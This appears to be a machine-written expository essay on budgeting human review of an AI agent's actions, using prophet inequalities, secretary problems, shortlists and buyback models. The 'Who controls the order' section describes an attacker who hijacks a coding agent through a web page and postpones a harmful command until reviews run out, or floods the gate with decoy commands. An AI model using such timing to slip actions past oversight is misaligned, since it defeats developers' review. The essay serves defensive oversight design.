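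With fewer than five reviews, the same recipe can let in too many routine actions. Suppose the gate has two reviews for three actions. Two of the actions are almost certain to be worth 1, and the third is worth 10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The threshold that two actions exceed on average is so low that the gate holds anything with a positive value. In a third of the possible orders, the action that could be worth 10,000 comes last, after the gate has used both reviews, so the gate secures only about two thirds of OPT. Arnosti and Ma fix this by setting the threshold according to how many reviews the gate will use, instead of how many actions will exceed it.

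These results were developed with vaccine appointments in mind. Officials allocating those appointments faced the same trade-off. New York first set strict eligibility rules and had to discard doses, then widened eligibility and set off a scramble for appointments.

The table compares the guarantees for small budgets.

| Rule | Order of arrival | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 5 | ℓ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
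| Fixed threshold (Chawla and colleagues) | any | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.682 | 0.724 |
| Adaptive rule, Alaei's formula | any | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.698 |
| Adaptive rule, best γ (Jiang and colleagues) | any | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Fixed threshold (Arnosti and Ma) | random | 0.632 | 0.729 | 0.825 | 0.860 |

For these budgets, a random order helps more than an adaptive rule. Chawla's fixed threshold beats Alaei's formula until the budget reaches about 20 reviews. Adaptive rules do better with larger budgets, because a fixed threshold's loss in the worst order shrinks only in proportion to √(log ℓ / ℓ) as the budget ℓ grows. *Tightness without Counterexamples*, a 2022 paper on prophet inequalities, gives a general method for computing the best guarantee a fixed threshold can achieve.

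The advantage of adapting is clearest when all the values come from one distribution. Kong and Murthy show that, for long streams and a large budget of ℓ reviews, the best adaptive rule loses at most about log ℓ / (8ℓ) of OPT. If that formula is already accurate at 25 reviews, the loss is 1.6%, compared with 8% for the best fixed threshold. Fixed thresholds lose more because they do badly on streams where nearly every action is worth 1 and, very rarely, one is worth far more. A fixed threshold must either spend reviews on routine actions and risk missing the valuable one, or save them for a valuable one that usually never comes. An adaptive gate can save its reviews for the valuable action for most of the day, then spend what is left on routine actions near the end.

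Kong and Murthy's result holds for a fixed distribution as the stream grows, whereas in a true worst case the distribution can be different for each stream length. The distribution must also satisfy a regularity condition on extreme values, which most textbook distributions do. Within that class, the loss disappears in long streams unless the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an enormous value falls off slowly. That exception may well apply to agents, since one deleted database can do more harm than thousands of bad file edits.

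### Who controls the order

"Any order" can mean several things, and the differences matter if someone is trying to get a harmful command past the gate. Feldman, Svensson and Zenklusen (2015), in *Online Contention Resolution Schemes*, distinguish three adversaries. An offline adversary fixes the order before the stream begins. An online adversary chooses each next action after seeing what the gate has done so far. An almighty adversary chooses the order knowing every value and all of the gate's random choices in advance.

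An attacker who has taken control of a coding agent through a web page, and who can see which commands the gate pauses, can postpone the worst command until the reviews run out. This attacker is an online adversary, and the adaptive rule that Jiang and colleagues analyze keeps its guarantee against one. When an action arrives, the rule needs only the probability that the action would exceed the threshold. The guarantee is no better against an offline adversary, and it fails against an almighty one, who can exploit the coin tosses.

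Chawla's fixed threshold keeps its guarantee even against the almighty adversary. If fewer than ℓ of the other actions exceed the threshold, the gate will hold a candidate that exceeds it, wherever that candidate comes in the stream, so the proof does not depend on the order. At small budgets, the guarantee is only slightly lower than it would be without this robustness. For two reviews, it is 0.586 instead of 0.615.

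The other rules depend on the order in which decisions arrive. Working backwards requires the operator to know that order in advance. Arnosti and Ma's threshold and all the secretary rules require a random order, which an attacker who controls the timing can prevent.

All three adversaries control only the order of the actions, and the values remain independent draws. An attacker who sends the gate many alarming but harmless commands changes the distribution the values are drawn from, so none of these guarantees apply.

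### When the loss stops growing

A rule with a fixed competitive ratio can lose more as the stream gets longer, because 5% of a month's averted harm is far more than 5% of a day's. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017) prove in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* that the loss need not grow if the values are independent draws from one known distribution with finitely many levels, as when a triage system labels actions low, medium or high. The best rule's regret, which is OPT minus the rule's expected total, then stays below a constant, regardless of the number of actions or the budget.

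Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.7, 5 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.1, and the developer can review 25 of 100 actions. The prophet would hold all the high actions, about ten, and use the remaining reviews on medium ones. The medium actions are all worth the same, so it doesn't matter which ones the prophet holds. The gate can therefore match the prophet exactly if it never runs out of reviews before a high action and never leaves itself with more reviews than it can use on medium ones.

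Arlotto and Gurvich's Budget-Ratio policy does this using the ratio of reviews left to actions left. It always holds a high action. It holds a medium one only when the ratio is at least 0.2, halfway between the 10% of actions that are high and the 30% that are medium or high. It holds a low one only when the ratio is at least 0.65, halfway between that 30% and 100%.

The ratio starts at 0.25, so the gate holds high and medium actions. These make up 30% of the stream, which uses up the budget too fast, and the ratio falls. Once it drops below 0.2, the gate holds only high actions, which make up 10%, and the ratio rises. It stays near 0.2 for most of the day. The correction weakens toward the end, but by then few actions remain to be affected.

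A rule that ignores how many reviews remain, apart from stopping when there are none, cannot correct itself like this. With 100 actions, it might hold every high action and each medium one with probability three quarters, which uses 25 reviews on average. The number of actions it selects typically varies by about four either way, or by about 43 if there are 10,000 actions. When it selects too many, the reviews run out and the gate misses high actions at the end of the day, and when it selects too few, some reviews go unused. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that, for mid-range budgets, the regret of any such rule grows at least in proportion to √n, even if its probabilities change over the day on a fixed timetable.

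The constant can be large because it depends on the highest value and on the probability of the rarest level. In an example that Arlotto and Gurvich credit to Kleinberg, the middle one of three levels has probability 2ε, and with a stream of about 1/ε² actions even the best rule has a regret proportional to 1/ε. The result is therefore most useful when each label is fairly common. It also assumes that all actions with the same label are equally harmful, so the regret excludes any loss from differences within a label.

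A simple ratio rule can do worse when values are continuous. Kong and Murthy examine a common one which, with j reviews and t actions left, holds an action if its value is in the top j/t of the distribution. Earlier analyses assumed that the budget grows in proportion to the stream, but Kong and Murthy question whether that fits a case such as 25 choices out of 600. They find that when the budget is a vanishing share of the stream, the rule's loss compared with working backwards can grow without limit. With one review, the rule gets only about half of what working backwards gets, although its share approaches the best possible as the budget grows.

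### The harm that remains

A rule can avert almost as much harm as the best choice of reviews and still leave several times as much harm behind. Suppose reviews cost nothing and avert all the harm in the actions they cover. If a day's actions carry 100 units of harm and the best choice of reviews averts 99, 1 unit remains. A rule that achieves 95% of that reduction averts 94.05 units and leaves 5.95, almost six times as much.

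On such a day, the ratio must be about 0.99 to keep the remaining harm to at most twice what the prophet would leave. Alaei's formula gives a ratio that high only when the budget is at least 9,798 reviews.

Bounding the remaining harm directly means choosing n − ℓ actions to let through so that their total harm is as small as possible. Researchers study this as the minimization version of the prophet problem, and here the gate can do far worse than the prophet. In the two-action stream that limited the gate to one half, the first action carries 1 unit of harm and the second has a 1% chance of carrying 100. Either choice at the gate leaves 1 unit on average. The prophet lets the second action through whenever it is harmless and the first otherwise, which leaves 0.01 on average. The gate averts just over half as much harm as the prophet, but it leaves 100 times as much. Making the disaster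 rarer and larger can increase this factor without limit.

Azar, Biran and Fiat (2026), in *Multi Choice Min Prophet*, show that the problem extends beyond two mismatched actions. In their setting, a chooser must select exactly r of n items and keep the sum of their costs low. For any r from 1 to n − 1, no rule can keep the expected cost within a constant factor of the prophet's, even when all the costs come from one known distribution. This is the gate's problem with r = n − ℓ, where the selected items are the actions left unreviewed, provided that each review averts all of an action's harm. So when choices are final and at least one action must go unreviewed, no rule can guarantee on every stream that the remaining harm is at most twice, or even ten times, the prophet's.

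A guarantee is possible when the costs are bounded. Li and Wu (2026), in *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs*, assume that every cost lies between 1 and b and that the chooser takes one of n items. When all the costs come from one distribution, they give a rule whose cost is at most b^((1−1/n)^n) times the prophet's. This factor is at most 2.34 for b = 10, and the rule requires only b and n. When the distributions differ, the factor rises to 2√b, or about 63 for b = 1,000, and no rule can do better than a constant multiple of √b.

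This model does not suit an approval gate. Taking a single item means letting one action through and reviewing all the others, but a developer with a limited budget lets nearly all actions through. The model also sets the minimum cost at 1, which excludes harmless actions, and these are most of what an agent does.

Azar and colleagues try to avoid this problem by letting the chooser take more than r items and counting only the r lowest costs. When r = 1 and the order is random, a simple threshold rule keeps the cost to at most twice the prophet's and needs very few selections on average. In the worst order, any rule that stays within a constant factor of the prophet's cost needs at least on the order of n/ln n selections on average, which grows almost as fast as the stream's length, n.

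For a gate, an extra selection would mean letting an action through and later calling it back for review. That might work for an email that waits a few minutes in an outbox, but not for a folder that has already been deleted. The guarantee would also be of little use here, because for large r it needs some constant multiple of r selections. When a developer reviews 25 of 1,000 actions, r is 975, and a gate that could select all 1,000 would have the prophet's view of the whole day.

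A bound on regret is more useful here than a ratio. The day's total harm is the same whatever the gate does, so any harm it doesn't avert remains. If a rule averts at most 30 units less than the prophet on average, it also leaves at most 30 units more. With a few common levels of harm, Arlotto and Gurvich's policy keeps this extra harm below a constant, however long the stream. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because 30 extra units can be a huge multiple of what the prophet leaves when the prophet leaves almost nothing.

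## Holding more actions than can be reviewed, and swapping

The rules so far treat every hold as final, but a held action can be released before anyone reviews it, to make room for a more dangerous one that arrives later. Ezra and colleagues study this kind of problem, which they call ℓ-out-of-k selection. The chooser decides on each item as it arrives and may take up to k, but only the ℓ most valuable count. If k = ℓ, all choices are final, while if k equals n, the number of items, the chooser can take everything and sort it at the end, as in a batch.

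Ezra and colleagues had employers, computer schedulers and airlines in mind. An airline can sell more tickets than it has seats, then pay some passengers to take a later flight. The model applies to an approval gate only by analogy, and only if the reviewer can wait.

### Two descriptions of one problem

In an equivalent version of the problem, the gate can hold only ℓ actions at a time, but it can make up to k − ℓ swaps, each releasing a held action to make room for a new one. Ezra and colleagues show the equivalence by turning a rule for either version into a rule for the other.

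1. Take any swap rule. It fills ℓ places and makes at most k − ℓ swaps, so over the day it holds at most ℓ + (k − ℓ) = k different actions. A chooser who takes those same actions stays within the limit of k, and the best ℓ of them are worth at least as much as the ℓ that the swap rule ends with.
2. Take any rule that selects up to k actions. A gate with ℓ places can hold the same actions and release the least valuable one whenever it has one too many. At that moment the rule has already selected ℓ better actions, so the released one could not have counted in the end. The first ℓ selections fill the places, and each of the remaining k − ℓ causes at most one release.

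The two versions avert the same harm but cause different delays. In the first, the gate pauses up to k actions until the end of the day. In the swapping version, it pauses at most ℓ at a time and runs a released action as soon as a better one replaces it. Either way, released actions run late and unreviewed, with all their potential harm.

In the running stream, a gate with two reviews, one swap and a threshold of 5 holds the 7 and the 9. When the 8 arrives, the gate releases the 7, which runs five steps late, and ends the day with 9 + 8 = 17. If the developer had already reviewed the 7, releasing it would not free a review for the 8, and the total would be 7 + 9 = 16. The equivalence therefore assumes that the reviewer starts only after the stream has ended, or at least does not review any action that the gate may still release.

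Holding actions suits some streams better than others. A single coding agent often needs the result of one command before it can propose the next, so a long hold stops its work. Refunds, outgoing emails and the commands of many unrelated agents can wait without stopping the stream.

### Why the limit on swaps matters

If swaps are free and unlimited, the gate ends the day holding exactly the actions that the prophet would choose. It holds the first ℓ actions, then swaps whenever a new action is worth more than the least valuable one it holds, so after every step it has the best ℓ actions so far. An action that drops out of the best ℓ can never return, because later arrivals can only push it further down.

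On the running stream, this takes three swaps. The gate first holds the 3 and the 1, then replaces the 1 with the 7, the 3 with the 9, and the 7 with the 8. The threshold of 5 gets the same total of 17 with only one swap because it never holds the 3 or the 1. A threshold of 3, which got only 10 when choices were final, gets 16 with one swap.

The number of swaps needed to keep the best ℓ at all times depends on the order. If the values rise all day, every action after the first ℓ requires one, so a stream of 1,000 actions with 25 reviews takes 975 swaps. In a random order, the action at position i is among the best ℓ so far with probability ℓ/i, and the expected number of swaps is only

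ℓ × [ 1/(ℓ+1) + 1/(ℓ+2) + … + 1/n ].

For 1,000 actions, this is about 6.5 swaps with one review and 92 with 25 reviews. When the gate has fewer swaps than it needs, it has to choose which good actions to pass over.

### One review and several holds

Ezra and colleagues give a rule for a gate that may hold k actions when the developer can review only one. The operator needs to know only the distribution of the day's highest value. The rule holds the first k actions whose values exceed a threshold τ, set so that the day's highest value stays below τ with probability (2/3)^(k−1). With ten holds, this probability is about 0.026, so no action exceeds the threshold on about one day in 38.

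The rule misses the highest value if that value is below τ or arrives after the gate has used all its holds. The proof bounds both risks. Slightly simplified, it has four steps.

1. Let pᵢ be the chance that action i exceeds τ. The chance that no action does is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + …)). The threshold fixes that chance at (2/3)^(k−1), so the expected number of actions above τ is at most (k − 1) ln 1.5, which is less than k/2.
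2. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of independent events can stray above its average, then shows that k or more actions exceed τ with probability at most e^(−k/6).
3. Suppose the highest value of the day is x. Every other action is then worth less than x, which can only make it less likely to exceed τ. The gate therefore still has a hold left for the highest value with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/6).
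4. The days on which the highest value stays below τ are the days on which it is lowest. They make up a share (2/3)^(k−1) of all days, and so contribute at most that share of OPT.

Together, the steps give

expected reward ≥ (1 − e^(−k/6)) × (1 − (2/3)^(k−1)) × OPT ≥ (1 − (3/2)e^(−k/6)) × OPT.

David Assaf and Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 2000 that the same information is enough to guarantee at least 1 − 1/(k+1), and Ezra and colleagues set out to improve that result. In the new guarantee, the loss shrinks exponentially in k instead of in proportion to 1/(k+1). The old guarantee is still better for up to 20 holds. The new formula gives no guarantee for one or two holds and becomes better at 21, when both are above 0.95.

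The gate is much less likely to run out of holds than the formula implies. With ten holds, the Chernoff bound puts the chance at no more than 19%. But step 1 shows that the expected number of actions above the threshold is at most 3.65, and under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance of ten or more is below 0.5%.

The proof that one threshold guarantees half of OPT extends to several holds and gives even better guarantees. It again splits the reward into the threshold τ and the excess above it. The gate gets τ whenever at least one action exceeds the threshold, and the full excess of the highest value whenever it has a hold left when that value arrives. The guarantee is the smaller of these two probabilities, so the best threshold makes them equal. For independent actions, the probability that k or more exceed the threshold is never higher than for a Poisson count with the same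 probability of being zero, so an operator can calculate the guarantee for each k.

| Guarantee for one review | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Ezra and colleagues | none | 0.090 | 0.348 | 0.717 | 0.946 |
| Assaf and Samuel-Cahn | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| Direct calculation | 0.682 | 0.792 | 0.907 | 0.987 | above 0.999 |

With two holds, the operator should choose the threshold that the day's highest value stays below on about 32% of days, compared with 50% (the median) for a single hold. The threshold can be slightly lower because holding a moderately risky action no longer uses up the only hold. In the example stream, a gate with one review and a threshold of 4.5 held the 7 and missed the 9. With a second hold, it holds both, and the developer reviews the 9.

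Some loss is unavoidable unless the gate can hold every action. Ezra and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/(2k+2)!, however many of the k held actions count and even if the chooser knows every distribution. For two holds and one review, their proof uses three actions. The first is worth 3 with probability 1/3, the second 5 with probability 1/5 and the third 6 with probability 1/6, and each is otherwise worth nothing. The best rule holds the first two actions that have a value, because later actions are worth too little on average to justify waiting. On one day in 90, all three have a value, and the gate loses one unit because it holds the 3 and the 5 and misses the 6.

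The prophet averages 2.5 units a day on this stream, so the gate loses about 0.4%. This is far below the 32% that the fixed threshold may lose with two holds. Rules that adapt during the day may close part of the gap. Ezra and colleagues mention other guarantees for several choices. Assaf, Samuel-Cahn and Larry Goldstein derived these from recursive formulas and had to evaluate most of them numerically.

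### Several reviews and several holds

The same reasoning extends the last section's fixed threshold for several reviews to swaps. Its guarantee was the smaller of μ, the average share of the reviews used, and δ, the probability that at least one review is left at the end of the day. With swaps, the gate runs out of holds instead of reviews, so δ becomes the probability that at least one of the k holds is left.

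The proof needs one extra observation. If an action is among the best ℓ of the day, few other actions are worth more than it is. That can only reduce the number of actions above the threshold, so it does not make running out of holds more likely. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and setting μ equal to δ for a Poisson count gives these guarantees:

| Reviews (ℓ) | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps |
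|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.792 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 0.747 | 0.800 | 0.905 |

The first swap helps most when there is only one review, because a single bad hold then wastes the whole budget. Swaps also help with larger budgets. Five reviews and five swaps guarantee just over 90% of OPT, while a gate whose choices are final needs 97 reviews to reach 90% under Alaei's formula.

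Swaps also lower the best threshold. When choices are final, the threshold should be high enough that, on average, fewer actions exceed it than there are reviews. With five reviews and five swaps, the best threshold is one that about 6.2 actions exceed on average, so the gate holds more actions than the developer can review and releases the lowest-scoring ones.

As with final choices, this guarantee holds for any order of arrival, even one an attacker controls. The operator needs to know only the average number of actions above each score. Ezra and colleagues' own rule for several reviews requires even less information, just a single sample of past values.

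### Random order with unknown values

Extra holds also help when the gate has no prior information about the values and the actions arrive in random order. With one review, this is the secretary problem with several choices, which John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller introduced in 1966. The gate succeeds if it holds the action with the highest value. *A combinatorial proof for the secretary problem with multiple choices* (Liu, Milenkovic and Moustakides, 2023) gives the best rule and its chance of success on long streams.

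| Holds | Share of the stream let through before the first hold | Chance of catching the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.368 |
| 2 | 22.3% | 0.591 |
| 3 | 14.1% | 0.732 |
| 4 | 9.1% | 0.823 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.883 |

With two holds, the gate lets the first 22.3% of the stream through and then holds the next action worth more than everything before it. It may use the second hold on another such action, but only after 36.8% of the stream has passed. Each hold's starting point depends only on how many holds are left, so the last can always be used from 36.8% and the one before it from 22.3%, whatever the total. In the table, the chance of success in each row is the sum of the starting points down to that row, so with two holds it is 0.368 + 0.223 = 0.591.

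With ten actions, being able to hold two instead of one raises the probability of catching the highest value from 0.40 to 0.65. The best rule then lets the first two actions through, instead of the first three. On the running stream, it holds the 7 and the 9, and the developer reviews the 9.

Liu and colleagues derive these numbers for a slightly different problem, in which the chooser may ask an infallible expert whether the current candidate is the best of all, including those still to come. The expert lets the chooser stop early but does not change the best rule or the chance of success. A human reviewer cannot act as this expert, because the reviewer does not know what an agent will propose later. Without the expert, a chooser with many holds usually keeps using them until near the end of the stream, so the developer's review has to wait until then.

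Ezra and colleagues show that no rule with k holds can catch the highest value in a long stream with a probability above 1 − e^(−k). In a random order, the action at position i is the highest so far with probability 1/i, so a gate that lets the first share x of a long stream through and then holds every new high uses ln(1/x) holds on average. If the gate may use k holds on average, it can start holding at x = e^(−k). It then misses the day's highest value only if that value comes earlier, which happens with probability e^(−k). For two holds, the limit is 0.865, but the best rule achieves 0.591 because it must stop at two holds even on a day with many new highs.

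For several reviews, Ezra and colleagues divide the stream into ℓ + 1 segments, numbered from 0 to ℓ. In segment j, the gate holds an action if it is among the j highest so far and a hold is left. It is strict at first, when a high rank means little, and becomes more generous later. They illustrate this with three reviews, four holds and the values

2, 9, 3, 5, 4, 7, 6, 10.

The gate lets the 2 through. In the next three positions it holds only a new high, so it holds the 9. In the last four positions it holds any value among the three highest so far, so it holds the 4, the 7 and the 6. That uses up its remaining holds, so the 10 runs unreviewed. The gate gets 9 + 7 + 6 = 22, while the prophet gets 26.

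On long streams, with suitable segments, the rule guarantees at least

1 − ℓe^(−(k − 8ℓ)/(2 + 2 ln ℓ)) − e^(−k/6)

of OPT. The formula is useful only when k is more than eight times ℓ. It rises above zero at 9 holds for one review, 19 for two, 49 for five and 228 for 25. A gate with 25 reviews and 1,000 actions would need only about 117 holds on average to keep the best 25 at all times. The formula applies however long the stream is, but it needs more holds than this simple method until the stream reaches roughly 86,000 actions.

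A simpler rule gives a better guarantee with 25 reviews. The gate lets the first 5% of the stream through, then holds every action that is among the 25 best so far. Each of the day's 25 best actions has a 5% chance of falling in that first 5%. If it comes later, the gate holds it as long as any holds are left. On a long stream, the gate uses about 25 × ln 20 ≈ 75 holds on average and would need more than 100 on fewer than 1% of days. With 100 holds, it gets at least 94% of OPT when actions arrive in random order, and it needs no advance information about their values. With 50 holds, letting the first quarter of the stream through gets about 74%.

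Like Dynkin's rule, this rule needs only the order of the scores and lets every action in the opening stretch run unreviewed. Holding extra actions shortens that stretch from more than a third of the stream to a twentieth.

*Submodular Secretary Problem with Shortlists* (Agrawal, Shadravan and Stein, 2018) calls the actions that the gate holds before the final choice a shortlist. To find the single best action with probability 1 − δ, its method lets the first δ/2 of the stream through, then adds each action that scores higher than all earlier ones to a shortlist of at most 4 ln(2/δ) actions. For a 90% chance, the shortlist needs room for 12 actions, however long the stream is. This is generous, since the best rule reaches 88% with five.

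Their theorem for several reviews covers any objective that depends on at most m of the shortlisted actions, including the total of the ℓ highest values, for which m = ℓ. A shortlist of (2ℓ + 3) ln(2/ε) actions guarantees 1 − ε of OPT. For ℓ = 25 reviews and a 90% guarantee, that means holding 159 actions, compared with 247 under Ezra and colleagues' formula.

### When reviews overlap in value

All these rules add up the values of separate reviews, which overstates the total when two bad commands come from the same misunderstanding. A value function is submodular if an item adds no more value to a set than it would to any subset of that set.

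Overlap makes the problem hard even in a batch. The obvious greedy method picks the action with the highest value, then the one that adds the most to the first, and so on. It guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total, and no known method of practical speed guarantees more for large problems. When actions arrive in random order and choices are final, the best guarantee that Agrawal and colleagues could cite was only 1/e, or about 37%, with unlimited computing time and about 23% without it.

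A shortlist removes most of this gap. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the gate may hold some constant multiple of ℓ actions, it can secure

1 − 1/e − ε

of the best total, less a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ. Their algorithm divides the stream into windows and each window into slots. It looks for the action in each slot that adds most to those chosen so far, and uses the short method for finding a single best action to do this online. It tries many sequences of slots in parallel, because it cannot know in advance which slots contain the useful actions.

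The result shows what is possible in principle, but its constants are too large for practical use. For ε = 0.1, the proof requires tens of trillions of reviews before its guarantee applies. A gate can still use the greedy idea and score each new action by how much reviewing it would add to reviewing the actions already on hold. A second command that follows from the same misunderstanding would then score low.

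Overlap also sets a limit that does not exist when values add up. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the shortlist is a vanishing share of a long stream, no rule can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best total, even with unlimited computing power. Their example has one large action and many small ones. Suppose the large action is worth 10 and each small one is worth 1 by itself. When the large action is also reviewed, nearly every small one adds only 0.5 because the two reviews overlap, but ten of the small actions do not overlap with it and still add 1 each.

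The prophet reviews the large action and these ten, for a total of 20. The gate cannot identify the ten until the large action arrives, and in a random order about half of them have already passed by then. It gets 10 for the large action, 5 for the useful small ones that come later and 2.5 for five others, for a total of 17.5. A gate could do better by holding nearly all the small actions from the start, but then its shortlist would be almost as long as the stream.

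### Swaps do not bound the remaining harm

Extra holds bring the gate close to the prophet in harm averted, but not in remaining harm. Esfandiari and colleagues study a chooser who must take one of n items and wants the lowest cost. They show that without swaps, the chooser can pay at least 1.11ⁿ/6 times as much as the prophet, even if all the costs come from one distribution. For 100 items, this factor is above 5,000. They also prove that letting the chooser swap the item once still allows no finite guarantee.

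The proof uses three items. The first costs 1 for certain. The second costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise about 0.0101. The third costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. On 99% of days, the prophet takes the third item, which costs nothing. When the third item is expensive, the prophet takes the second, or the first if the second is expensive too. The prophet's average cost is 0.0002.

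The chooser pays at least 0.01 on average, whatever the rule:

- If the chooser passes over the first item, only the second and third remain. Both cost 100 with probability 1/10,000, which already adds 0.01 to the average.
- If the chooser takes the first item, one exchange is left. Suppose the second item turns out to be cheap. Exchanging for it costs 0.0101, while waiting for the third means paying 1 whenever the third is expensive, or 0.01 on average. If the second item is expensive, waiting again costs 0.01 on average.

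The chooser's loss is therefore 50 times the prophet's. With a probability of ε in place of 0.01, the factor is 1/(2ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. A random order helps little, because the three items still arrive in the bad order one time in six. Esfandiari and colleagues extend the result to the secretary model.

For a gate, the chosen item is the action it lets through. An exchange in this proof therefore means calling that action back, whereas a swap releases an action the gate has held. The difference matters in this example, where one action runs and the other two are reviewed. A gate with two reviews and one swap could hold all three actions and match the prophet exactly.

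A different stream shows that swaps at the gate have the same weakness. Suppose there are three actions, one review and one swap, so the gate can hold two of the three. The first action causes 1 unit of harm. The second causes 100 units with probability 0.01, and the third causes 100,000 units with probability 0.001. Both are otherwise harmless, and a review prevents all of an action's harm.

If the gate lets the first action through, 1 unit remains for certain. If it holds the first action, it has one hold left when the second arrives. If the second action is harmful, letting it through leaves 100 units. Holding it uses the last hold, so the third action runs unreviewed and leaves 100 units on average. The second action is harmful on one day in a hundred, so the gate again leaves at least 1 unit per day on average.

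The prophet reviews the worst action of the day, which usually leaves no harm. If only the first two actions are harmful, one unit remains, and if the third is harmful, an average of about 2 units remain. Overall, the prophet leaves about 0.012 units on average, so the gate leaves more than 80 times as much harm. This factor grows without limit as the later disasters become rarer and larger.

More swaps do not make it possible to bound the ratio of remaining harm while some actions must still pass unheld. For any k smaller than n, a longer stream of the same kind, in which each action's average harm equals the full harm of the one before, rules out a bound. Adding reviews does not help, because the stream can start with actions that are certain to be disasters, and these use up the extra reviews. A bound becomes possible only when the gate can hold every action, and the stream is then a batch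 again.

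## When a swap costs something, or a review comes late

The swaps in the last section were limited in number but carried no penalty. Releasing a held action can do some damage, for instance if the action has gone out of date while it waited. The buyback model allows any number of swaps but subtracts a penalty of f × v for releasing an action of value v, where f is a fixed rate. With one review, the gate's reward is the value of the action it ends up holding, minus f times the total value of the actions it released. If f is 0, swaps carry no penalty, and if f is very large, choices are in effect final.

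The model comes from advertising, where a website may sell a banner slot in advance, then pay the buyer to give it up if a higher bid arrives.

### Swapping only for a large improvement

A gate that swaps for every improvement, however small, can lose more in fees than its final action is worth. Suppose f = 0.1 and the values rise from 1 to 2 in steps of 1%, which takes about 70 actions. The released actions are worth about 100 in total, so the fees come to about 10, while the final action is worth 2.

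The remedy is to swap only when the new action is worth at least r times as much as the held one, where r is a fixed factor above 1. *Buyback Problem* (Ashwinkumar, 2010) extends this rule to more complicated constraints and credits the basic version to earlier researchers. To analyze the rule for one review, let x be the value of the action the gate holds at the end.

1. The last action that the gate released was worth at most x/r, the one before it at most x/r², and so on. These values add up to at most x/(r − 1), so the fees are at most fx/(r − 1).
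2. The gate passes over an action only if it is worth less than r times the held one. The held value never falls, so the day's highest value is at most rx.
3. Dividing the smallest possible net reward by the largest possible highest value gives a competitive ratio of at least

(r − 1 − f) / (r(r − 1)).

A larger r reduces the fees but makes the gate pass over better actions. The best choice is r = 1 + f + √(f(1 + f)), which gives a ratio of

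1 / (1 + 2f + 2√(f(1 + f))).

The 1 + f in the formula for r is the break-even point, because a swap gives up the held value and incurs the fee. The square root adds a margin for the fee due if the gate later releases the new action too. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (2026) builds the fee into a wider family of allocation rules by multiplying the value of whatever they release by 1 + f. Those rules also swap less readily as the fee rises.

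With f = 0.1, the best factor is about 1.43 and the ratio is 0.537. On the running stream with one review, the gate holds the 3 and swaps it for the 7, with a penalty of 0.3. The 9 is less than 1.43 × 7 ≈ 10, so the gate keeps the 7 and ends the day with 6.7. A gate that swapped for every improvement would have ended with 9 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 8. The factor protects against a slow climb in the values, which this stream does not have.

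The guarantee holds for any values in any order. Even in the earlier stream, where each value is a thousand times the one before, the gate can keep swapping to the larger value, and its total fees stay below f/999 of the final value.

No deterministic rule has a better ratio in the worst case, but a randomized one does. In the rule from *Randomized Online Algorithms for the Buyback Problem* (Ashwinkumar and Kleinberg, 2009), the gate draws a random grid of values, each r times the one below, and rounds each action's value down to the grid. It can then swap whenever the rounded value improves, since every improvement is at least a factor of r. When this procedure selects an action to hold, the gate holds it only with probability equal to its rounded value divided by its true value, so the expected reward is the same as if the rounded values were the true ones.

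With f = 0.1, the best spacing is about 1.65. Rounding preserves 79% of the value on average, and at least 85% of that remains after fees, so the ratio is 0.666. In general, the best ratio is 1/z, where z is the number above 1 that satisfies

z − ln z = 1 + ln(1 + f).

To show that no rule can do better, Ashwinkumar and Kleinberg use a value that rises smoothly from 1 and stops at an unknown level, reaching level x with probability 1/x. A gate that swaps often accumulates high fees, and one that swaps rarely is likely to hold an item whose value is much too small when the rise stops.

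The randomized guarantee holds when the values and their order do not depend on what the gate does. If an attacker can watch the gate and choose each action in response, randomization gives no advantage, and 0.537 is again the best possible ratio.

With several reviews, the same guarantees hold if the gate compares each new action with the least valuable one it holds. If the gate must also assign each action to one of several reviewers who would get different value from it, the guarantees are weaker for small fees. For f = 0.1, *Online Resource Allocation with Cancellations* (Ekbatani, Feng and Niazadeh, 2022) finds a best ratio of 0.45 for deterministic rules, and 0.595 for randomized rules when every reviewer has a large budget. At low fees, the difficulty is choosing the right reviewer before later actions are known. Once f reaches 1/3 for deterministic rules, or about 0.36 for randomized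 ones, the rising values are the harder problem and the ratios are the same as with one reviewer.

### Knowing the distributions

An operator with good records can do much better. *Prophet Inequalities with Cancellation Costs* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2024) adds the buyback fee to the prophet model and gives the best possible ratio for one review at every f. The table compares these ratios with those for a gate that knows nothing in advance.

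| Fee rate f | Nothing known, deterministic | Nothing known, randomized | Distributions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.537 | 0.666 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.420 | 0.578 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.457 | 0.737 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.373 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.304 | 0.600 |

When f is at least 1, the ratio with known distributions is (1 + f)/(1 + 2f), which falls toward 1/2 as the fee grows. A longer formula covers f between 1/3 and 1. Below 1/3, the ratio comes from a differential equation that has to be solved numerically, and the 0.88 in the table comes from a numerical search over the paper's hardest streams.

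Allowing swaps therefore improves the guarantee even when the fee is high. With a fee equal to the full value of the released action, the guarantee is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when every choice is final. The deterministic rule that doesn't use the distributions guarantees less than 1/2 once f exceeds 0.125. An operator who knows the distributions would then do better than this rule by making every choice final and using the ordinary threshold.

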